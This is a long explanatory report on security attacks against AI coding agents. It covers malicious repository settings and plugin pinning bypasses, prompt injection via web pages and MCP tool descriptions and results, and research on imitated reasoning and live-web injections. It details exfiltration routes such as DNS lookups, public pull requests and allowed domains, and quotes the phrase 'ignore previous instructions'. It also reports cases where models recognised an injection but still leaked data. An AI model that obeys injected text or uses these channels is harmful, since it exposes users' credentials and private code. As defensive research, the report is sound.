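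Vendors and researchers disagree about whether code that runs after the trust prompt is a flaw. In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reported that one click on the prompt could start a repository's code in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Anthropic declined the report. It holds that a user who trusts a folder has consented to the project's entire configuration.

Hooks and tool servers are useful because they start automatically, and a developer who trusts a project will probably run its code soon anyway. But the user has to decide whether to trust the project before the agent has read any of its files, even though one reason to use an agent is to get help reading unfamiliar code. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* also found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI asked once and kept relying on the answer after a later pull had changed the commands that run at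 start-up, so the user may not have agreed to any of the commands that now run.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) and AI Productivity each describe a flaw, since fixed, that let a cloned repository stop Claude Code from showing the prompt.

### Plugin4Shell

Plugins bring in code from a repository the user may never have opened. A plugin is an add-on that can bundle skills, hooks and tool servers. Developers usually install it from a marketplace, a catalogue that points to the plugin's own repository. Red Hat (2026) warns that the components of Claude Code plugins run outside any sandbox with the user's full permissions, and that a plugin's author can change the code after someone has reviewed it.

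A marketplace can guard against such changes by pinning the plugin. It records the 40-character hash of the reviewed version, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked which version they received. Git lets people name branches (parallel versions of a project) almost anything, and a branch name can take precedence over a hash. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore get the agent to install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned.

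AIR, a security company, calls this a zero-click attack because the agent can install the altered plugin without any action by the user. That is true of the last step, but the user must already have the plugin and the attacker must control its repository. AIR earlier counted 925 skills in use whose repositories outsiders could take over, affecting 134,000 agents, which suggests that the second condition is plausible. However, AIR sells a vetted marketplace and has an interest in large numbers. It also concedes that a marketplace could block the attack on three of the four agents by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like hashes.

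Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June. OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, and AIR verified that fix on 12 August. Microsoft had no fix for Copilot when AIR published, and Digital Matters, in *Plugin4Shell* (2026), found no sign of one in Copilot's release notes in late September. Google will not patch Gemini CLI, which it is retiring for most users. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ.

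### Fixing the harness

Better models can't prevent these attacks. Rapid7 reports that in goose, the command ran before the agent had contacted a model. Injection probes and action classifiers don't help either, because they examine only what enters the context and what the model proposes. Nor does approval of individual commands, because the harness requests approval for the model's commands but starts its own helpers without it.

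The most dependable fix is to ignore everything the repository supplies, including Git's settings, until the user trusts the folder. Nizry recommends this order, and Microsoft's editor has followed it since 2021. The drawback is small, because the agent can wait a few seconds to learn which branch it is on. Removing dangerous settings from each Git call is a useful second defense, but it works only if the developers know every such setting and remember every call.

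Waiting for the user to trust a project does not block the routes Datadog found, which open once the user agrees. To address those, the harness could extend the check that Codex applies to hooks, showing the user each program the project would start and asking again when the list changes. It could also refuse to take some settings from a project. Anthropic did this for plugin options in July 2026, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207*.

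Running helper processes inside the sandbox would limit the damage when these checks fail. This should be easy for Git, since a status query only has to read the project folder and needs no network access. MCP servers are harder to confine because many are built to reach outside services, often with the user's credentials.

In the meantime, users can protect themselves by updating their agents and cloning a project rather than accepting it as a folder. For unfamiliar code, Datadog recommends a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. A hostile setting can still run its command there, but an attacker could steal little of value.

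## How does a web page the agent fetches lead to a command?

A web page has no settings for the harness to run at start-up, so an attack through a page depends on the model. The page enters the context as text, and the shell does nothing until the model writes a command. Suppose the failing test in Ana's date library stops with an unfamiliar error message, and her agent looks it up:

1. The model calls the search tool with the error message as the query. In Claude Code, the tool returns titles and addresses but no page content.
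2. The model picks a promising result and requests the page.
3. The harness retrieves the page and adds its text, or an answer drawn from it, to the context as tool output.
4. The model chooses its next action. Someone has posted on the page that a missing package causes the error, with a command to install it. The model writes a shell call containing that command.
5. The harness applies the checks it would apply to any other command, and the shell runs it.

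If the post is honest, this is the help Ana wanted. A hostile post can look the same but name a package that the attacker controls. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the security company Cymulate disclosed an attack on the widely used Codex CLI for Windows. A crafted page could lead to code execution by combining an injection with the hijacking of a program on the machine.

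### Fetch tools and curl

An agent with a shell can usually get a page through either a dedicated fetch tool, which may shorten or filter the text, or a shell command such as curl, which prints whatever the server returns or saves it as a file.

According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code's main model uses the fetch tool, it usually asks a question about the page, and a separate model reads the page and returns only the answer. This should help against instructions unrelated to the question, such as an order in an article about time zones to upload private files, but it should help less when the main model has asked how to fix an error and the attacker has presented the hostile command as the fix.

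Codex reduces the risk in a different way. Its search tool normally uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, so the agent doesn't contact the live site, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explained in May 2026. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted, since a hostile page can get into the index. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes company rules that limit its own staff to cached pages. Where no such rules apply, giving Codex full access, with no sandbox, also switches the search tool to live pages by default, which leaves the agent with the least protection against both hostile pages and harmful commands.

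An agent may also turn to curl because its web tool filters out part of a page. rhyannonjoy's *Key Findings for Codex's Web Search Behavior, GPT-interpreted* reports that in tests of Codex's desktop app, the web tool often returned an extract of about 200 words, and getting the full page required curl and extra network permission. Claude Code does not approve curl automatically by default, and Codex normally gives shell commands no network access. But if a Claude Code user allows shell commands outside the sandbox, blocking a site in the fetch tool does not prevent curl from reaching it.

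Anthropic's fetch tool for developers, which is separate from the one in Claude Code, opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation (Willison, 2025). An attacker therefore cannot trick the model into leaking a password by making up an address that contains it. But addresses from earlier search results and fetched pages are also allowed, so an attacker can still lead the agent from one page to another.

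Converting a web page to plain text can make an agent more likely to follow an injected instruction. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 injections from live pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text stripped of its markup, 1.1% when they received the HTML, and 0.2% when they received the server's full response. This is probably because markup shows which text is hidden, and a simple conversion to plain text removes the markup but keeps the hidden text. Failed runs also explain part of the difference, since 25.8% of the runs with full responses failed, mostly because the input was too long, compared with 0.7% of those with plain text. A safer converter would discard hidden text before removing the markup.

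### What the owner of a page controls

A browser leaves out much of a page's content when it displays the page to people. About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were invisible to readers. Some were in code comments or in data meant for search engines, and others were ordinary text in the same colour as the background or covered by another element. Just over half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends before the page. Curl prints headers only on request, so a coding agent would often miss those.

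The owner also decides how the server responds to each request. The server can redirect the agent to another site, so the text may not come from the address that Ana saw. It can also send a file, such as a script. Many installation guides give a single command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. If the agent uses such a command, the script never enters the agent's context, much as in the 0DIN demonstration.

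A server can give agents a different page from the one people see, which is called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists several ways to tell visitors apart, including the name in the request, the network address and whether the visitor runs JavaScript. Claude Code's fetch tool is easy to recognise because its requests give a name beginning with "Claude-User".

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how often sites treat agents differently from browsers. The researchers requested each page as a browser and as an agent at nearly the same time, changing only the declared name, and used repeated browser visits to discount ordinary changes such as rotating headlines. Of the 10,000 most popular sites, 74% gave "ChatGPT-User" the same page, 21% refused it and 5% gave it an altered page. Text written only for agents was rare. Genuine agents probably meet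 fewer refusals, because a real Claude fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation.

These results are reassuring about popular sites, but an attacker could use an obscure page written to match one error message. Cloaking would make such an attack hard to investigate, because Ana could open the same address in her browser and find nothing wrong.

### Documentation, package pages and error searches

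According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (2026), Codex searches the web when it encounters an unfamiliar library or a build error. The agent then lacks the knowledge to judge what it reads, and it expects to find commands. An instruction to install something would look odd in an encyclopaedia article but is normal on a package page.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) considers an attacker who changes only documentation. The altered instructions lead the agent to install a package from the wrong source, one with a slightly misspelled name, or a vulnerable version. A developer typing the command might pause at the misspelling, but the agent may run it without pausing. Installing a package can run its code immediately, without further instructions from the attacker.

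The attacker often doesn't have to own the site, because anyone can publish a package with its own description page, post an answer in a forum or comment on a bug report. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a GitHub issue whose author asks for help with a failing script. Codex runs the script to reproduce the problem, and the script sends the latest change in the user's project to an outside server.

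Restricting an agent to reputable sites therefore gives only partial protection. OpenAI's preset list of allowed sites for software development includes GitHub, npm and PyPI (the main registry for Python packages). Developers need all three sites, but they all host text and code from strangers.

### The role confusion experiment

Ye and colleagues ran the most direct test of prompt injection through a web page against an agent with a shell. The agent's only tool was bash, and its working folder held a .env file, where developers often keep passwords and keys. The user asked for a short summary of a web page and warned the agent not to execute any malicious commands in it.

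The pages were 100 Wikipedia articles, each with a hidden instruction to find the .env file and upload it to a remote server. A browser would not have displayed the instruction, but the agent read the page's raw HTML. In a second version of each page, the researchers added a paragraph that imitated the model's own reasoning, the notes that some models write before they act, and ended with the conclusion that the upload was allowed.

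Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to upload the file, even if the upload failed. The instruction alone succeeded on 0% to 2% of pages for five of the models and on 26% for gpt-oss-20b. With the imitated reasoning, it succeeded on 56% to 70% of pages, depending on the model.

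Their explanation is that models infer who is speaking from style more than from role labels. The page was labelled as tool output, but the added paragraph sounded like the model's own thinking, so the model trusted it as if it were. To test this, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on the same passages under each role label, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. In four open models, the probes still gave the messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

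A persuasive argument is unlikely to be the reason the imitated reasoning worked. Two further tests support this, though both used harmful requests in a chat, without an agent. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style of the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. With the style kept, absurd arguments succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

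The evidence from agents for this explanation comes from another 1,000 attempts, which used the same command and varied only the text framing it. The more strongly a probe identified the command as user text, the more often the agent obeyed, from 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest probe scores to 70% in the group with the highest. This is a correlation, and the framings may have differed in other ways that affected the results, but it held even among framings that claimed the same role.

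Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks. Their results fit this explanation, including the low success rate of the plain instruction, but they probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. All six models in the agent test date from 2025, and the researchers expect further training to help models detect this imitation. Newer models may therefore do much better on the same 100 pages. If Ye and colleagues are right, a new imitation could still work until developers train against it.

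### Injections on the live web

In laboratory studies, researchers write the hostile pages themselves. To find out what real sites contain, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts, or roughly eight pages per million. Results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

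Their main purposes were as follows. The same text can count towards more than one:

| What the injected text was for | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Making the model produce garbage | 8,469 | 6,987 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Revealing that the reader is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 |
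| Triggering a destructive command | 157 | 141 |
| Extracting secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Most of the people who wrote these injections were site operators trying to annoy, detect or keep out automated readers. Only the last two rows resemble the attacks that worry users of coding agents, and Khodayari and colleagues think even those were aimed mainly at customer-support agents.

However, the search was poorly suited to finding attacks on coding agents. It relied on phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which partly explains why 99% of the injections it found were direct attempts to override the model's task. An attacker who writes a plausible installation step doesn't need such phrases. The archive would also miss pages that a server shows only to agents. The researchers acknowledge that the count is therefore a minimum. It is also weak evidence of how common carefully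 disguised attacks are.

Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google reported similar findings in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). They also searched Common Crawl, then used Gemini and human reviewers to check the matches. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to deter AI readers, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to obtain private data, and several sites contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine, though Google considered these unlikely to succeed. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the increase is hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

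Neither study identifies an agent that obeyed one of these pages in real use. In the summarising tests, models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs. Six times, a model recognised the malicious instruction and still followed it. The models in these tests had no tools.

### Clicking and running commands

Many web agents work inside a browser, where they click buttons and fill in forms. A malicious page can make such an agent misuse any account the user is logged in to, for instance by sending a message or buying something. The browser normally prevents the page from accessing the user's files, but an agent with a shell can access them unless a sandbox blocks it.

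*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates both kinds of harm. The researchers misled Claude in Chrome, a browser agent, into clicking something the user had not chosen. They also misled Claude Code into installing a package by making a GitHub comment appear to contain a maintainer's advice. Following that advice seemed a reasonable way to carry out the user's request, so the text did not have to override the request.

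Some agents have both a browser and a shell. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested one of them, OpenClaw, on a real virtual machine. In 50 of the 169 attacks, the agent fetched a hostile post written like a tutorial. Across all channels, 10.7% to 29.6% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. These figures include 15 group-chat attacks that worked on every model. Against the most resistant model, three of the other 154 attacks succeeded, so at most three of the 50 web posts did.

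## How does the output of an MCP tool lead to a command?

Agents also read outside text from issue trackers, chat channels, support tickets and databases, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. When its maintainers released a new version in July 2026, they reported nearly half a billion downloads a month for its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

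*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes the protocol's three roles. The host is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor. A client inside the host manages the connection to each server. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the network.

The specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives the example of a weather server:

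1. The client asks the server which tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the tool's parameters.
2. The harness normally puts these definitions into the context.
3. The user asks about the weather, and the model writes a call to the tool `get_weather` with the location "New York".
4. The client sends the call to the server, which runs its own code and returns a short text with the temperature.
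5. The harness adds this result to the context, and the model chooses its next action. If the agent has a shell, that action can be a command.

The server therefore supplies text at several points:

| Text from the server | When it usually enters the context | What it is meant to inform |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | before the model's first action | which tool to call |
| Parameter descriptions | together with the tool description | what to put in the call |
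| Result | after a call | the next step or the answer |
| Error message | after a failed call | how to correct the call |

Nothing limits the text to its intended purpose. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined the code of twelve frameworks, mostly software libraries for building agents, and found that none had a deliberate defence against poisoned tool descriptions.

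### A hostile server

Whoever writes an MCP server also writes its tool descriptions. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that instructions hidden in a description could make Claude Desktop and Cursor send private data to an attacker. The company named this attack "tool poisoning".

Suppose Ana adds an MCP server for looking up time zones. Its author has written in the tool's description that assistants should create hello.txt in the home folder before they begin any work. When Ana next asks about a failing test, that instruction is already in the model's context. The model may write a shell command that creates the file without calling the time-zone tool. An injection probe that checks only tool output would then miss the attack.

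Reading the description before installing the server helps only if the description stays the same. The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a server the user has approved can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull.

A hostile server that runs on Ana's own machine without a sandbox doesn't need to fool the model, because it already runs with her permissions. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) includes a server that reports success to the model while opening a remote shell for the attacker. Poisoned tool descriptions are more useful to an attacker when the server runs elsewhere or inside a sandbox, because the attacker can use them to reach Ana's machine through the agent's other tools.

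### An honest server with a stranger's text

An MCP server that is working as intended can return an issue, chat message, ticket or database row that contains malicious instructions. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) confirmed that 95 MCP tools could pass injected instructions to an agent. Its detector identified 94 of them from their descriptions alone, which suggests that the risk usually comes from a tool's stated purpose rather than a hidden programming error.

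The best-known example involves GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent read issues and code and open pull requests for the user. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner describe the attack in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 26 May 2025). They set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, then a new model.

1. The attacker posted an issue on the public repository, asking for more information about the project's author.
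2. The user asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues.
3. Claude called the tool that lists issues, and the attacker's text entered the context.
4. Claude used the same server to read the user's private repositories.
5. Claude opened a pull request on the public repository that contained the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Anyone could read it.

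Each permission made sense on its own. The agent needed to read public issues to help with bug reports, to read private repositories to help with private code, and to write pull requests to propose changes. Together, these permissions let a stranger's text enter the context and gave the agent both private data to collect and a public place to post it. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison pointed out that this one server met all three of his conditions for data theft.

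The server worked as designed, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching it. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of each call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant mainly recommended limiting the agent's access, for example with a rule that a session may use only one repository. That rule would have stopped the attack at step 4, but it would also prevent ordinary work that spans several repositories. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules. Its demonstration includes no success rate and is weak evidence about today's models.

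In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning MCP tool calls on public repositories for passwords and access keys, and gave prompt injection as one reason. The scanning blocks a common form of theft, but it would probably not have flagged a salary or a plan to move abroad.

### Ordinary shell output

Hostile text can reach the model the same way without MCP. When Ana's agent runs the failing test, the test runner's report enters the context, and such reports often quote the value that caused the failure. If someone has put an instruction in the test data, the report can repeat it just when the model is looking for something to fix. In the 0DIN demonstration, an error message in the terminal was enough to lead Claude Code to the attacker's setup script.

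Removing MCP servers doesn't prevent hostile GitHub issues from reaching an agent. An agent that reads issues with a command-line program receives the same text as shell output. If the program uses the same broad credentials, the agent can also access the same private repositories.

### The Cursor flaw

In the GitHub case, the injected text misused tools that the agent already had, but a 2025 flaw in Cursor allowed injected text to add a new tool. Aim Labs discovered the flaw and called it CurXecute. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, records it as CVE-2025-54135.

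The attack began when the agent used an MCP tool to read a message containing injected instructions. These led the model to edit mcp.json, which lists a project's MCP servers. Through this edit, the attacker could set a command as the program for a new server, and Cursor ran it.

Cursor required approval when the agent edited an existing hidden settings file, but not when the agent created a new one. If the project had no mcp.json yet, the agent could write it without asking. Aim Labs also found that Cursor saved a suggested edit before the user had answered, so the command ran "even if the user rejects the suggestion", as SC Media quotes its report.

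Aim reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and GCVE lists 1.3.9 as the first safe version. The record includes two severity scores, 8.5 and 9.8 out of 10, partly because the assessors disagreed about how difficult the attack was. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw that August.

The attack worked by changing settings, as in the Copilot flaw that Maloyan and Namiot describe, so a harness has to protect the settings as well as the shell.

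### From one server to another, or to bash

One MCP server can influence how the agent uses another, even if the two never communicate. The model usually sees all the servers' descriptions and results in the same context, and any of this text can affect its next call.

The NSA describes a demonstration with a trusted server for WhatsApp and a malicious server, whose tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. To make the attack harder to notice, the malicious server offered a harmless description at installation and changed it after its second use. The WhatsApp server accepted the agent's request because it was valid and the agent was authorised.

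Two servers can also offer tools with the same name, so that a call meant for one goes to the other. The specification doesn't require the harness to prevent this, but recommends adding a prefix for each server to the tool names. It advises against using the server's name as the prefix, since another server may have the same name.

A tool can sometimes misdirect an agent just by returning a false value. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, built a database server with a tool that returned the wrong person's pass key. When asked which doors Emma could open, the agent put this key into an otherwise correct database query and reported the doors that John could open. The tool's result contained no instruction for a probe to detect. The consequences can be worse if an agent puts a false file path or package name into a shell command.

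Their study compares ordinary MCP with a newer design in which the model writes one program that calls several tools. Intermediate results stay inside the program, which saves computation and keeps much of the servers' text out of the model's context. But if the program fails, the model reads the error message and writes a new program. In one test, a hostile tool put an instruction in its error message, and the agent's next program created an administrator account with full access. The sandbox could not prevent this because the agent was allowed to use the tool that creates accounts.

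Felendler and colleagues say this attack is possible only in the newer design, which seems too strong. The specification recommends that harnesses pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself, and an agent using ordinary MCP could also respond to such an error by creating an account. The researchers tested four attacks with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so their results illustrate how the attacks work but are weak evidence about current models.

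### Weaknesses in the protocol and in its use

Several of the weaknesses Shen and colleagues catalogue are in the protocol itself. Tool descriptions are free text, and MCP does not check them for instructions. It doesn't require a server to prove its identity cryptographically, and it gives the client no way to verify that a tool is still the one the user approved. Signed descriptions would solve much of the last problem, though a hostile author could still sign a description that contains malicious instructions.

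Other weaknesses come from how people use MCP. In the GitHub case, the user gave the agent access to more repositories than the task required. Shen and colleagues also list users who approve requests without reading them and developers who rely on the model to enforce security. A better protocol could make narrow permissions easier to set up, but somebody would still have to choose them.

They also blame the protocol for placing every tool's description in the model's context, which they say the specification requires. Felendler and colleagues disagree, and the evidence favours their view. The current specification lets developers choose how to present tools, and the newer design loads only the definitions a task needs.

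Studies comparing MCP with other ways of connecting tools suggest that it adds some risk. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a benchmark in which attacks spreading between servers succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) found a smaller increase of 7 to 15 percentage points, but it compared new runs with published figures from earlier benchmarks, so differences between the agents may explain part of the increase.

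On the Model Context Protocol blog in March 2026, the protocol's maintainers argued that any agent with an unrestricted shell is one injected instruction away from losing data, with or without MCP. In their view, MCP only makes it easier for users to combine a server that reads private data with another that reads strangers' text. This explanation fits the GitHub and WhatsApp cases well. However, it does not excuse the protocol's lack of a way to detect changed descriptions, which remains a gap however carefully people choose their servers.

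### Measured success rates

Shaikh and Montaruli published the most informative current measurements in November 2026. They tested combinations of 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, actually running the tools. Most scenarios poisoned a tool's description, while others used parameter descriptions, results or notifications. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 combinations, or 22.9% of those counted.

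Success usually meant that the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted. In 23.0% of the successful attacks the agent also contacted the attacker's server, and in a further 12.1% the server verifiably received the secret. The share of all counted combinations with a confirmed theft is therefore much smaller:

0.229 × 0.121 ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%

Attack success depended far more on the model than on the framework. In nine of the frameworks, between 23% and 26% of attacks succeeded, a spread that chance could easily explain. Across models, the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Against Claude Opus 4.8, 8 of 530 attacks succeeded, and the model explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection but still made the call that sent the data, so a harness that only showed the user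 this warning would be too late to prevent the leak.

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases built around 45 real servers, in which more capable models were often easier to exploit. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%. Fable 5 is far more capable than those models, yet it almost never fell for the newer attacks. Both studies used prepared attacks, so neither shows how Fable 5 would do against an adaptive attacker.

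COPEX, published in October 2026, reports much worse results, with an average attack success rate of 64.4% over 3,375 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate of the nine models, at 44.3%, followed by Sonnet 4.6 at 45.1%. GPT-5.5 reached 67.5% and Grok 4.3 81.6%. Part of the difference comes from what the benchmark counts. Some of its attacks redirect network connections or exploit the client without anything reaching the model, and one of these succeeded against every model. But even among attacks that entered through servers and their tools, Opus 4.7 had a rate of 44.2%. That group includes misbehaviour by the server itself, so the figure measures how exposed the whole system is and is a poor guide to how often the model acts on injected text.

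### What the maintainers have changed

In March 2025, MCP's maintainers added annotations that let a server mark a tool as read-only, destructive or in contact with outside parties. A harness can use these to decide when to ask for confirmation. A hostile server can mark a destructive tool as read-only, so the specification requires clients to distrust annotations from servers they do not trust. The November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also requires servers to sanitise their output and recommends that clients check results before passing them to the model. It does not explain the difficult part, which is how to recognise an instruction in ordinary text.

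The July 2026 release of MCP was mainly a technical redesign. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it removed sessions, tightened the rules for login credentials and began to phase out a feature that let servers have the user's model generate text. A server can now pause a call to request the user's confirmation, for example before deleting data. This helps honest servers prevent accidents, including some caused by an injection, but it does not protect users from a hostile server, which will not request confirmation.

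The new version also forbids servers from changing their tool lists as a side effect of other requests, which appears to rule out the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. The lists may still change over time, and a hostile server can ignore the rule. None of the listed changes separates instructions from data or requires new approval when a tool's description changes.

Some open proposals address the problem more directly. GitHub and OpenAI engineers have drafted annotations for trust and sensitivity, and an interest group is considering whether tool results, as well as tools, should carry annotations. The proposal was still a draft in spring 2026, according to the group's Model Context Protocol page. Such labels could let the harness track where data came from and require approval for a shell command once the agent has read text from an untrusted source, though they would not make the model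 resist an injection.

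## What can an attacker do once a command runs?

Once the shell has run an attacker's command, it matters little whether the instruction came from a repository, a web page or a tool. The command that Ana's agent ran created an empty file, but a different one could have stolen her passwords or changed what her computer does the next time she opens a terminal. A single line can also download and start a longer program, and after that the attack no longer depends on the model.

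### What a developer's account exposes

Developers keep many credentials on their machines, because much of their work consists of connecting programs to other services. An agent has legitimate uses for some of them:

| What a command can reach | Why the agent may need it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables, named values that a program inherits from the one that started it | Tests may need a database password, and the harness may need an API key, the secret string that identifies its user to the model's provider | Passwords and keys, often in plain text |
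| SSH keys, which log the user in to servers and code platforms | Fetching and pushing code | Access to the same servers and repositories |
| Cloud tokens | Deploying or inspecting a service | Databases, stored files, and computing time at the owner's expense |
| Package-registry tokens | Publishing a release | A way to send malicious code to everyone who installs the package |
| Source code | Almost everything it does | Trade secrets, and flaws to exploit later |
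| Browser data, such as login cookies | Rarely anything | Access to sites where the user is logged in |

Some of these credentials are protected. A passphrase can encrypt an SSH key, many cloud tokens expire within hours, and browsers usually encrypt saved passwords, although malware running as the user can often decrypt them. But an attacker can sometimes use a credential without reading it. Many developers run a helper program that holds an unlocked SSH key and uses it for any program in the account, so an attacker's command can use the helper to push code.

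Ana's agent needs only the date library and its test runner to fix a failing test. It can reach more than that because the harness runs as Ana and normally inherits her terminal's environment variables. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* describes the potential damage from Claude Code as extending to the user's "full home directory, credentials, and network stack", and notes that users have to turn on the sandbox themselves.

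Restricting the shell doesn't protect these files from the rest of the harness. In October, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Claude Code Desktop Flaw Let Malicious HTML Steal Developer Credentials* that Noma Labs had found that a malicious HTML file could steal local credentials and private keys through the preview pane in Claude Code's desktop app.

Agents also make new copies of credentials. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves the command in a settings file in the project folder, along with any password it contains. In early November 2026, the security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub pages. *SecBlog Weekly 011* (Reed, 2026) reports that 1,122 of them, or 1.1%, contained a real secret. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports 2,539 credentials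 in 1,994 repositories, a total that also covers file histories, shared settings and saved agent transcripts. Apiiro did not test the credentials, so some may no longer work. These developers published their secrets without an attacker's help, but saving credentials this way also makes injection more dangerous, because an agent sandboxed to the project folder can still read the file.

### How the data leaves

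The simplest way to exfiltrate data is a direct web request. A command can upload a file to the attacker's server, or put a short secret in the address of a page there and request it, which records the secret in the server's log. Almost any feature that contacts a website can be used to leak data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists loading an image and giving the user a link to click as examples.

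The request can also come from a browser. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. A web page posing as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. These led Gemini to collect credentials and code from the user's project, then have a second agent, which controlled a browser, send the data to a malicious site.

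An attacker can use name lookups to send out stolen data even when a firewall blocks connections to unknown sites. Before a computer contacts a site, it requests the site's network address from the domain name system (DNS), and intermediate servers pass the request to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server. If a command looks up a name in that domain that contains a stolen key, the attacker's server receives the key as part of the name. A full domain name can have about 250 characters, so one lookup is enough for most keys. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* showed how to steal an API key from a local file this way. The attack used a flaw in the confirmation step that OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) rates as high severity.

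An attacker can also have the agent post the data on a code platform as a commit, comment or pull request, which is how Invariant's GitHub demonstration ended. Blocking unknown addresses doesn't help, because the agent uses the developer's own login on a site it contacts regularly. If the repository is public, anyone can read the post, and deleting it later doesn't remove copies people have made or notification emails GitHub has already sent.

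Finally, an attacker can send data out through a domain that the user or the vendor has already allowed. For example, the agent must usually be able to reach its model provider. Application Security Standards' *Protect AI API Keys Like Production Credentials to Prevent Breach* recounts a laboratory demonstration in which researchers at the security company Darktrace used Anthropic's own file service to take a 1 GB file from a machine. They first needed access to the machine and a stolen API key, but they exploited no flaw in Claude. The check for allowed domains can also be faulty. OSV's *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* (2026) describes a flaw that let requests to some attacker-controlled domains pass Claude Code's check for trusted ones.

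### A key through a download counter

CVE-2026-54316, a flaw in Claude Code, turned an allowed domain into an exit for stolen data although the agent only downloaded files from it. The domain was huggingface.co, a site where people publish AI models and datasets. Claude Code's fetch tool treated the whole domain as pre-approved, including repositories that an attacker had created. According to the official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the attack worked roughly like this:

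1. The attacker publishes files on Hugging Face and gets injected text into the agent's context.
2. The injected text leads the agent to read a secret and then request particular files from the attacker's repository. The harness asks for no confirmation.
3. Hugging Face counts each request as a download.
4. The attacker reads the download counts and works out the secret from the files that the agent requested.

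The agent never uploads anything. The information is in its choice of files. If each request distinguishes 64 possibilities, enough for upper- and lower-case letters, digits and two symbols, it carries

log₂ 64 = 6 bits

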